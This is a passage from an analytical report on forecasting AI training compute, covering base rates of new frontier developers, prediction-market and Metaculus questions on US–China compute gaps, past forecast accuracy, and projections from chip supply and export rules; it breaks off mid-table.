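| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9×10^24 | 16% |
| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning | October 2024 | Just under 10^25 | Just under 20% |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | October 2024 | 2.5×10^25 | 50% |

ByteDance's place is the least certain because, according to *Compute-intensive models*, the parameter count for Doubao-pro comes from a post on a Chinese website and the amount of training data is a guess. The true number of newcomers is probably higher than ten, because Epoch AI searched systematically only for models above 10^25 FLOP, and half that much compute was enough to qualify in 2024.

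Ten newcomers appeared between March 2023 and February 2025, or about five a year. At that rate, another four or five would have appeared between Grok 3's release and the end of 2025, but none is known. Some may be missing because many recent models have no compute estimate, but the main reason is that Grok 3's release raised the record sevenfold. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, released two months later, used 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which was 3 per cent of the record but would have been 22 per cent in January.

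Eight of the ten newcomers arrived during the 14 months when the record stayed at 5×10^25 FLOP. A run one-tenth that size took about 3.5 million H100-hours, or $7 million at $2 an hour. Nvidia needed only 6,144 H100s to reach 36 per cent of the record. Since Grok 4 raised the record, a run one-tenth its size has taken about 35 million H100-hours, or $70 million at the same price. If that run accounted for 12 to 23 per cent of the developer's research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for final runs at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, the developer would need to spend $300 million to $600 million on research compute in total, more than either company spent in 2025.

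The base rate also depends on who counts as an incumbent. If applied in March 2023, the moving threshold (a run within a factor of 100 of the record in the last two years) would remove at least Nvidia and Zhipu AI from the list of newcomers, because both had helped to train very large language models in 2021 or 2022. Counting only start-ups would also remove the large companies and the government institute. Counting only companies founded after 2019 leaves four: Inflection AI, Mistral, xAI and 01.AI.

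| Rule | Period | Newcomers within a factor of ten | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone except the four incumbents of 2023 | March 2023 to February 2025 | At least 10 | 5 a year |
| Anyone except the four incumbents of 2023 | February to December 2025 | None known | – |
| Start-ups founded after 2019, except Anthropic | March 2023 to December 2025 | 4 | 1.4 a year |
| Companies on the 2019 list, except Google and OpenAI | March 2023 to December 2025 | 3 of 11 | 27% |

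Only the last row gives a success rate, because only the 2019 list includes companies that never did a large run. The three that succeeded are Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 56 per cent. The companies on the 2019 list were also rich, and experts had picked them as likely spenders, so the rate for a typical start-up must be much lower. On Epoch AI's list of developers with large models, seven of the eight that were not among the four incumbents came within a factor of ten, but this much higher share doesn't measure a newcomer's chances, because the list leaves out developers that failed to train a large model.

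Of the ten newcomers that came within a factor of ten of the record, only xAI still had a known run in that range at the end of 2025. Inflection AI, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, four months after Inflection-2. Forecasters should therefore assign a much higher probability to a newcomer *reaching* a tenth of the record by some date than to a newcomer being there *on* that date.

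For the next few years, about one start-up a year seems a reasonable starting estimate, or fewer if the record jumps again and more if it stalls. Rental contracts can show whether a particular start-up has a chance. Reflection AI, an American start-up, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for chips, according to Epoch AI. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for probably 280,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, Reflection AI would get about 46,000, enough for a run of 1.6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. That is nearly a third of Grok 4's training compute. Such a run would also be within a factor of ten of the true record if GPT-6 Astra took 7.8×10^26 FLOP, but not if it took 2.9×10^27.

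## Forecasting questions, prediction markets and expert surveys

A base rate extrapolates from the past, but people using their judgement can also allow for new chips, contracts and laws. On the forecasting website Metaculus, forecasters submit probabilities or ranges, and the site publishes a combined forecast, usually a median. The RAND Forecasting Initiative does much the same with questions chosen to inform policy. On Manifold, anyone can write a question and others bet play money on the answer, so a price of 73 per cent means that the traders together put the probability at about 73 per cent.

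Such forecasts are most useful when many people take part and the question matches what the reader wants to know, but questions about training compute often meet neither condition.

### Who will reach 10^27 FLOP by June 2027?

On 17 September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question on whether a US entity, and separately a non-US entity, will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP. The model must have a publication date no later than 31 May 2027, and any kind of AI model counts, including image generators and models for biology. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates and the developer gives no figure, the administrators will consult experts or other research organisations.

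In mid-December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported consensus forecasts of 81 per cent for a US entity and 55 per cent for a non-US entity.

The American figure is easy to defend, because a run of 10^27 FLOP is only twice the size of Grok 4's. The non-US figure looks much too high. The largest estimated run by a Chinese developer was GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and no other country outside the United States had a larger one unless Google DeepMind counts as British. Reaching 10^27 FLOP by the end of May 2027 would take a 28-fold increase in about 17 months. The growth rates that Epoch AI fitted for China, 2.9-fold to 3.5-fold a year, would produce roughly a fivefold or sixfold increase in that time.

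Google DeepMind may be the explanation. It had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs less than a fifth of that. A forecaster who expects the next large Gemini model to count as non-US could reasonably answer 55 per cent. Others may have been thinking of secret Chinese runs, or of Chinese companies training abroad, which would count because the question goes by the developer's country. The consensus does not separate these views, so it is not a forecast about China alone.

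### Manifold's markets on Chinese runs

Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China before 2025* set a pattern that later markets copied with higher thresholds. If no report giving the run's location and a valid calculation of its compute appears before the deadline, the answer is "no", even if a run did exceed the threshold.

The table compares each price with the growth needed at the time to reach the threshold, starting from the largest Chinese run in Epoch AI's current estimates. The January 2025 prices come from a list of related markets beside Manifold's *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*. The May 2026 price comes from Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China before 2027*.

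| Threshold (FLOP) | Deadline | Price | Date of price | Growth needed in the Chinese record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | End of 2024 | 77% | 2024 | None after GLM-4 in January 2024 |
| 10^26 | End of 2025 | 57% | January 2025 | 2.8-fold in a year |
| 10^26 | End of 2026 | 73% | May 2026 | 2.8-fold in under eight months |
| 10^27 | End of 2027 | 44% | January 2025 | 3.0-fold a year for three years |
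| 10^27 | End of 2029 | 66% | January 2025 | 1.9-fold a year for five years |

Market prices in January 2025 were sensible forecasts of Chinese compute. Meeting either of the two nearer deadlines required growth close to the Chinese trend, and traders gave each a chance of around 50 per cent. As far as outsiders know, the record for the largest Chinese training run then stopped growing, and no Chinese developer is known to have done a 10^26 FLOP run in 2025.

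The 73 per cent of May 2026 is harder to justify. By then the known record had not changed for 21 months, and a run could still fail the test by taking place in Malaysia or by going unreported. Only 13 people or programs had traded in the market, and automated accounts betting 15 to 25 units of play money had set some of the prices. One automated account bet on "no" at 86 per cent, citing the location and reporting risks, and put the true probability at about 68 per cent. A later automated comment justified a switch to "yes" with the claim that DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model had each reached 15 to 30 per cent of the threshold, but it gave DeepSeek-V3's compute as 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is 3 per cent of 10^26. It attributed the account's earlier bet on "no" to a placeholder value left over from an error.

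The 10^25 market had nine traders, one of whom asked whether GLM-4 counted. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4 used 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which was large enough, but the model also needed a published report that covered the location and the calculation. The market's background text listed GPT-3, from 2020, as the largest run reported as of 2023, although GPT-4 had come out in March 2023.

Manifold's *Will the largest machine learning training run (in FLOP) as of the*, a market on where the largest run up to the end of 2030 will have taken place, stood at 75 per cent for the United States in May 2026, with 14 traders. In Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave China a 25 per cent chance, with the middle half of answers between 15 and 50 per cent.

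The two numbers add up to 100 per cent by coincidence. The Manifold market depends on where the run took place, so an American company's run in Norway or the Gulf would settle it as "no". It also settles as "no" if nobody produces credible evidence that the largest run was in the United States, and the Metaculus question settles as "yes" for China in ambiguous cases. Secrecy therefore counts against the United States in both. If forecasters took these rules into account, their probability that China will actually be ahead must be lower than 25 per cent.

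### The 2030 gap: near parity or a misreading?

The Metaculus question *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP) between* (2025) concerns the gap between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. Its median of 3.1×10^25 FLOP, taken literally, means near parity. The exact definition of an authoritarian country matters little here, as long as the United States is on one side and China on the other.

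The rest of the distribution suggests that the forecasters did not expect parity in 2030. They put only 16.6 per cent on the lowest answer category, a difference below 10^24 FLOP, which includes every outcome in which the authoritarian side leads. If they had expected the two sides to be almost level, they should have given the authoritarian side nearly an even chance of leading. Their forecast instead gave the non-authoritarian side at least an 83 per cent chance of leading, although they thought it as likely as not that the lead would be below 3.1×10^25 FLOP.

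Even if the largest run in 2030 is no bigger than Grok 4, the crowd puts a third of its probability on a lead of between 0.2 and 6 per cent. It is hard to see what would justify this. Grok 4's size is also a low guess for 2030. In mid-2025, Metaculus displayed a forecast from its question on the largest training run beside the gap question. That forecast was 5.9×10^26 FLOP, already 19 times the median gap.

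Forecasts of capability provide another check. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead on several measures of AI performance to be about two months at the start of 2027. If the compute lag were also about two months, with fivefold annual growth and a largest run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the difference would be 1.2×10^26 FLOP, still about four times the median.

The most likely explanation is that the forecasts were out of date. Metaculus opened the question on 27 January 2025, when Gemini 1.0 Ultra still held the American record and the known gap to China was about 1.4×10^25 FLOP. A median of 3.1×10^25 would then have meant about twice the known gap, and the top of the answer range, 5×10^26, was ten times the record. Three weeks later, Grok 3 made this range obsolete. The table uses Epoch AI's current estimates for the known gap. The June 2026 median comes from a list of related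 questions beside another Metaculus question, *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many*, which is about training compute and economic growth.

| Date | Gap between the largest known US and Chinese runs (FLOP) | Median forecast for 2030 (FLOP) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.4×10^25 | Question opens | – |
| July 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 3.1×10^25 | 23 |
| September 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 2.8×10^25 | 24 |
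| June 2026 | 4.6×10^26 | 3.6×10^25 | 28 |

The median hardly moved while the known gap grew more than thirtyfold. Most of the 28 people seem to have answered early, or taken the range on offer as a guide to reasonable answers, and never returned to the question. A serious belief that China would catch up might produce the same median, but this seems much less likely because all 28 would have had to hold that belief with great precision. Forecasters should not use this median as evidence about 2030.

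### Shares of world compute and the number of frontier laboratories

Other Metaculus questions, about how compute will be distributed, have drawn more forecasters. A forecast from 78 people, listed beside *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment* in June 2026, put 62.8 per cent of AI computational performance in the United States on 1 January 2028.

That would be a fall from the 75 per cent that Pilz and colleagues found among known sites in early 2025, and from the 72 per cent in Epoch AI's count by destination. Because the question goes by location, American companies could cause the whole fall by building data centres abroad. The question also doesn't cover how much of the remaining 37 per cent would be in China.

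Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity held by a* (2025) had a median forecast of 25.4 per cent, among 85 forecasters, for the largest share held by a single organisation on the same date. Whether this implies more concentration than today depends on what "held" means. If it means owned, the forecast implies almost no change, because Google owned about 5 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents, or 23 per cent, at the end of 2025. If it means used, the forecast implies that the leading share will more than double in two years, because OpenAI used 1.7 million of roughly 16 million running chips, or 11 per cent.

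The number of frontier laboratories depends even more on the definition. In *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, Metaculus users dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked the site's forecasters to predict the count. The median forecast was 5.56 in September 2025, with an interquartile range of 4.2 to 7.7, and 6 in November, from 67 forecasters. A matching market on Manifold stood at 6.5 in December.

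Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs*, which uses the same notion of a frontier laboratory, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the four that qualified in April 2023. It adds that Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would qualify with about ten times as much training compute. Of these four candidates, only Meta had a known run above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

If a frontier laboratory is one with a known training run of at least a tenth of the record compute, four qualified at the end of 2025: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least a dozen qualified if the threshold is a hundredth of the record at the time the run was announced. Whether the crowd's answer of six is right can therefore depend entirely on which definition is used.

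### Questions about newcomers

No forecasting question appears to be about the size of a particular newcomer's future training runs. The closest ones are about whether any newcomer will join the leaders.

The Metaculus question *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs within two years of their founding?* (2024) had 14 forecasters in early 2025 and 33 that November.

| New leading laboratories before 2030 | Early 2025 | November 2025 |
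|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| 2 or 3 | 37.9% | 44.9% |
| 4 or 5 | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| 6 or more | 6.8% | About 3% |

*Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft questions for forecasters, uses a moving threshold of two orders of magnitude below the record training compute. Measured against that threshold, the crowd expected very few newcomers. Four start-ups founded after 2019 came within just one order of magnitude of the record between March 2023 and the end of 2025. At the same rate, about eight would do so between May 2024, when the question opened, and 2030. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, met the looser two-order threshold by December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 used about 7 per cent of the record compute.

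The crowd may have defined "leading" more strictly, or it may have expected rising costs to keep newcomers out. The lack of known newcomers after Grok 3 suggests that the second would have been a good reason for caution.

Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* stood at 90 per cent in April 2025. Any laboratory counts as new except OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Google, Meta, "Mixtral" (presumably Mistral), xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with their parents and subsidiaries. The model must rank first, share first place or be clearly second in performance. One trader noted that the list omitted Alibaba, Zhipu AI and several others. The creator added Nvidia and then allowed no further changes, so Alibaba, one of the world's largest cloud companies, counts as a new laboratory.

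Traders also found a loophole. If Meta released the best model for anyone to adapt, dozens of small companies could publish slightly modified versions and share first place. The market's creator first defended counting these versions, then excluded them.

The 90 per cent is only weak evidence of newcomers' compute, because the market resolves on performance. A trader proposed DeepSeek-R1 as a possible winner, and the market's creator called it "definitely a candidate", though its training had used only about 8 per cent of the record compute.

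### How accurate the forecasts have been

Few of these questions have resolved. The oldest forecasts come from the 2019 group that worked out rules for counting compute. Its members estimated the chance that the compute record would fail to double over some two-year interval by 2024. The three who wrote down final estimates gave 14, 20 and 25 per cent.

Growth in the largest known training runs very probably slowed almost immediately after AlphaGo Zero set the record in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, based on OpenAI's figure of a 300,000-fold increase since AlexNet. GPT-3 used 3,640 in 2020, roughly twice as much after more than two and a half years, and no run larger than AlphaGo Zero's is known between the two.

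In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, and 89 experts. About a third of the experts came from fields other than AI or existential risk. Participants forecast for four months, traded arguments in teams and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. One question asked for the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median answer was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts.

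Both medians were too low. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years*, the first part to resolve had an answer of $178 million. This must refer to 2024 or earlier, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025 is $490 million. By that figure of $178 million, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of at least five and the experts by a factor of three. A rougher check suggests smaller errors. At $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, a run the size of Gemini 1.0 Ultra would cost about $70 million to $105 million, which is close to the experts' median but at least twice the superforecasters'.

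Their reasons help explain the error. One team wrote that training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another calculated that the old trend implied a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion for 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Teams also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google and a shortage of text to train on. Those with higher forecasts cited competition between rich companies and the money AI products would earn.

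So the forecasters of 2019 expected rapid growth to continue just as it paused, while many of those in 2022 expected the pause to continue just as it ended. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed. The tournament's longer-range forecasts have aged no better. Hadshar and the institute inferred growth in spending of 6 to 11 per cent a year from the superforecasters' answers up to 2050, and 6 to 20 per cent from the experts'. Even at the fastest of these rates, $60 million in 2024 would become only about $175 million in 2030. (The rates are averages over 26 years, and some participants may have expected most of the growth early on.)

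Metaculus has done better on the size of the largest run, although its pages make this hard to see. A 2021 question covers the maximum training compute by several dates, in petaflop/s-days. Parts of it have resolved at 13,500, 31,700 and 321,000, equal to 1.2×10^24, 2.7×10^24 and 2.8×10^25 FLOP. The question's group page shows a median forecast of 17,000 above the result of 321,000, which looks like a miss by a factor of 19.

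That pairing is almost certainly a display error. Metaculus also shows the same median and quartiles (7,700 and 37,300) with a result of 13,500, and both versions give the crowd a baseline score of 26.7. A positive baseline score means that the crowd did better than a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole answer range. A crowd that put three-quarters of its probability below 37,300 would hardly have earned one with an outcome of 321,000. The score makes sense with an outcome of 13,500, since the median was only 26 per cent too high. Neither page shows the forecast that belongs to 321,000, so that result can't be counted as either a success or a failure.

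In a later reading, the median Metaculus forecasts for the two parts still open were 6.07 million and 71.9 million petaflop/s-days, or about 5×10^26 and 6×10^27 FLOP. The middle half of the forecasts for the later date spans a factor of more than 100.

The crowd did less well on the question closest to this report's subject. *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (Metaculus, 2023) asks how long a Chinese actor will take to do the same. Its 14 forecasters gave a median of 11.6 months, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 6.6 to 16.1 months. The first Western run of that size in Epoch AI's data is Grok 3, of February 2025, so the median pointed to early 2026 and the upper quartile to June 2026. No Chinese run of 10^26 FLOP was known in October 2026, 20 months after Grok 3. Unless one has taken place in secret, the lag already exceeds the crowd's upper quartile.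 Metaculus had closed the question to new forecasts on 2 January 2025, about six weeks before Grok 3 came out.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome on present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two years without a doubling of the record, by 2024 (2019 group) | 14–25% | Very probably happened |
| Largest run, earliest part known to have settled (Metaculus) | 17,000 petaflop/s-days | 13,500 |
| Cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 (2022 tournament) | $35 million and $60 million | At least $178 million, by Metaculus' figure |
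| Most expensive run, first part settled (Metaculus) | $128 million | $178 million |
| China's lag at 10^26 FLOP (Metaculus) | 11.6 months | More than 20 months |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP in China before 2026 (Manifold) | 57% | None known |

In two further questions, the crowd correctly expected newcomers to qualify as frontier AI labs. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved "yes" on 6 September 2023, with a final forecast of 85 per cent from 43 people. The Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B that month. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved "yes" on 28 May 2024, with a final forecast of 83 per cent from 136 people. Both forecasts were the last before the questions settled, when people may already have known about the models in question.

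The record is too short to judge forecasters in general. But in the last two misses in the table, forecasters expected China to reach 10^26 FLOP too early. A forecaster using similar crowd estimates for 10^27 FLOP should probably shift them towards later dates.

### Why the questions go wrong

Some of the errors were the forecasters' own, but question writers could have prevented others.

The most common fault is dependence on one dataset. Epoch AI's estimates decide the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question when a developer doesn't disclose its training compute. Those estimates can change substantially, and the figure for Grok 3 fell by a quarter within months. Unusually, the administrators will also void the whole question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 was released two months before that, and its compute estimate,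 labelled Speculative, is half the threshold. Doubling that estimate would void every forecast, including those about non-US entities.

Even correct estimates cause problems when they arrive late. The administrators wait for Epoch AI's figure, then settle the question as of the model's publication date and ignore all later forecasts. If Epoch AI decides in 2027 that GPT-6 Astra took more than 10^27 FLOP, the US part of the question will have ended on 3 September 2026, and anyone who forecast between that date and the decision will have been answering a question that was already over. The rule is fair because it stops people from scoring points with hindsight, but it makes the published consensus hard to interpret until the estimate arrives.

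If developers disclose too little about their training runs, nobody can resolve a question about them. Manifold's *Which AI 2027 predictions will be right* includes a forecast of a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP. At the end of 2025, the market's creator was still asking traders for evidence on whether such a model existed. Manifold's markets on China avoid this problem by treating the absence of a report as a "no", so they partly measure how openly Chinese developers and journalists write about compute.

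The questions also attract few forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) opened in September 2025 and had no forecasts a month later. By June 2026, eight people had answered the question about training compute and economic growth, and their upper quartile was 27 billion times their lower one. Long horizons give people little reason to take part or update their answers. Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022), a question about training runs, attracted 98 forecasters, a large number for this subject, but it stays open until 2123.

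Answer ranges have repeatedly been too narrow. Metaculus' question on the most expensive run stops at $1 billion, and the median for the last year listed is at that limit. Its question on the largest training cluster stops at 300,000 chips, and by November 2025 the entry for that year read "more than 300,000". A forecast at the end of the scale cannot show further growth, which is particularly damaging in a field where the record can rise sevenfold in a day.

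*Long list of AI questions* proposes to remedy several of these faults with a "resolution council", a panel that would settle each question with its own best estimate. The panel could weigh satellite images, chip deliveries and leaks without having to wait for a single database. For some questions, the list suggests that the panel settle on a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that a run had passed a threshold, which would suit secret runs well. The drawback is that forecasters must also predict the panel's judgement. Even without a panel, it would help to ask for the compute lag, allow a year for estimates to arrive and leave the top of the range open.

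Careful drafting cannot fully protect a forecasting question from changes in policy. In 2024, Metaculus asked whether the US government would deem that an AI model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. The forecast stood at 90 per cent, with 32 forecasters. Developers would most likely have reported such a run under an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question the same day. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than three times the threshold.

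## Projections from chip supply and spending

Projections from chip supply and spending have explicit inputs, so a reader can change one and see how much the projection changes. The assumptions behind a crowd's median forecast are seldom visible.

### How to build a projection

The calculation for one country has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computing power the world's chip makers will produce.
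2. Estimate the share that reaches the country.
3. Estimate the leading developer's share of the country's chips, which depends mainly on how much it can spend.
4. Estimate the share of those chips that the developer will put into one run.
5. Multiply by the chips' speed, their utilisation and the length of the run.

This is the hardware count for a single run, with the number of chips split into three factors:

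C = N × s × r × peak speed × utilisation × time

Here N is the country's compute stock in H100-equivalents, s is the leading developer's share of it, and r is the share of the developer's chips used for the run. Dividing the American result by the Chinese one gives the compute ratio R. The peak speed cancels because both compute stocks are in H100-equivalents.

Now let the largest American run, A, grow by a factor of g_US a year and the largest Chinese run, B, by g_CN. A year later the ratio is:

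(A × g_US) / (B × g_CN) = R × (g_US / g_CN)

The yearly growth of the American-to-Chinese ratio equals the American growth factor divided by the Chinese one. With 4.6-fold growth in the United States and 2.9-fold in China, the ratio rises 1.6-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has historically grown 4.6-fold a year. Spending on the largest cluster has grown about threefold a year, and the report's median projections are for computing power per dollar to grow 1.3-fold a year and the length of runs to grow 13 per cent a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the computing power used in the largest runs will grow 4.4-fold a year.

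A constant markup on chips in China raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute but does not make it keep growing. In April 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States. If that markup persisted, a Chinese company would get 45 per cent less for its money, but its compute could still grow as fast as an American rival's. A rising markup would slow that growth. The Chinese price rose from around 4 million yuan late in 2025 to 7 million by April, which cut what a given budget could buy by 43 per cent.

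### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

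The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only HBM from the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and XMC, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

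The share falls from 4 to 1 per cent because the 2026 figure includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled or ordinary memory and the 2028 figure does not, so the drop does not imply that Chinese production will shrink. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so Huawei's share doubles. Chips with ordinary memory make up half of Huawei's units in 2026 and, by Epoch AI's conversion, over 40 per cent of their computing power. If Huawei keeps making these chips, its 2028 share will exceed 1 per cent, but its published plans don't include any after this generation.

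Epoch AI also splits the gap into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times. China's memory shortage eases, but its chips fall further behind because export controls keep its manufacturers from buying the machines that print the smallest transistors. Nvidia's B200 came out in late 2024, and Huawei's first chip with nearly the same speed should arrive in late 2028.

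In July 2025 Epoch AI had named two bottlenecks, manufacturing and software. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, reportedly got working chips from less than half of its output, compared with 90 per cent at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's software for programming its chips came out twelve years after Nvidia's, and developers complained that it crashed often. Poor software lowers the utilisation in the formula and can stop a training run. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

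The 2025 article also shows how quickly such projections become outdated. It reported that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 chips that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, many of them with foreign parts. The article also said that China's next generation of chips might match foreign ones in memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. But the best chip of that generation reaches only 4 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the B300 and 22 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

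### Will China keep its share?

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, is more optimistic about Chinese supply. It estimates in *Why America Wins* that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 per cent, and it expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. In this projection, smuggling continues at its present rate and China's domestic production grows.

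The group's own figures suggest a slight decline in Chinese compute relative to American compute. The group reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and it estimates that sanctions made their compute about 60 per cent more expensive. If American companies paid the unsanctioned price, they were adding 4 × 1.6, or 6.4, times as much compute as Chinese companies. They already had 5 times as much, so the ratio would have risen.

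The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects the leading projects to be fairly close in compute. In its scenario, the Chinese government starts to pool the country's chips in 2026 and puts 10 per cent of the world's compute into one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. No Chinese project on that scale is publicly known. Horinger, one of China's larger sites, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, while a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was 2.2 million.

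### What export rules do to future supply

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) projected how much of the computing power produced in 2026 each country would get under different export rules. It mainly covered the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The institute's companion analysis covered the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

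| Rule for 2026 | US-to-China ratio of newly produced compute |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 to 49 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, Blackwell chips using 8-bit numbers | 1.3 to 4.0 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, Blackwell chips using 4-bit numbers | 2.1 to 6.7 |
| B30A exports | Less than 4 |
| B30A and similar exports from all US chip companies, most aggressive case | China leads by 1.1 |

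Blackwell chips run about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and H200s cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers. In late 2025, no developer was known to train large models using 4-bit calculations, so the 8-bit figures are the better guide to training.

In December 2025 the American government decided to allow H200 sales to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quoted an Institute for Progress estimate that, without restrictions, China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in the following year. The rule that took effect in January 2026 capped shipments at half the number sold to American customers, but Beijing's import restrictions, meant to support domestic chip makers, turned out to be the bigger obstacle. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission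 to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped shipping them. A projection that varies only American policy can therefore miss equally important decisions in Beijing.

Policy could also cut off China's supply of rented chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by over 60 per cent. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres with Chinese customers could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next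 year. If a B300 sells for about $40,000 and equals 2.5 H100s, that revenue represents 2.8 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies owned or rented a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026.

Not all of those chips would have served Chinese customers, and Chinese companies may find ways around the rule. But Nvidia says it will lose no revenue, because other buyers are waiting. If many of those buyers are American, the rule will raise the ratio both by giving American companies more chips and by leaving Chinese companies with fewer.

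### A worked projection for 2028

This projection compares the largest American and Chinese runs of 2028. Some inputs come from published estimates, and others are guesses.

**American chips.** The world had AI chips equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, it will reach 138 million at the start of 2028. The United States would have about 100 million of these if it kept its present share of 72 per cent.

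China had 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. Domestic factories might add about 1 million a year. Another 500,000 smuggled chips and 1.5 million rented abroad would bring the total to about 6 million. The total could be 4 million if smuggling and renting nearly stop, or 12 million if H200 sales resume at 2 million a year and renting grows.

**The leader's share.** OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 equalled about 11 per cent of the American stock. There is no good figure for the leader's share of China's stock, so the central value of 20 per cent is a guess. The upper limit of 67 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project's projection, in which a national project has 10 of China's 15 percentage points.

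OpenAI reports using 100,000 Blackwell chips for GPT-6 Astra, equal to about 14 per cent of the company's stock at the end of 2025. The projection assumes that a single training run uses 15 per cent of the chip stock in both the United States and China.

Epoch AI's projections start from a training run of 100 days in 2025. By 2028, the run still lasts 100 days in the lower projection, but about 140 in the median and about 225 in the upper. Epoch AI assumes 40 per cent utilisation for American runs and 30 per cent for Chinese runs, because Chinese hardware and software are weaker.

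With the central values, the largest American run takes 8.6×10^27 FLOP and the largest Chinese run takes 6.5×10^26, a ratio of 13. The Chinese run would be slightly larger than Grok 4's training run and would come about three years after it. The last two columns of the table show the ratio when one input varies over its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | United States (range) | China (range) | Ratio as the US input varies | Ratio as the Chinese input varies |
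|---|---|---|---|---|
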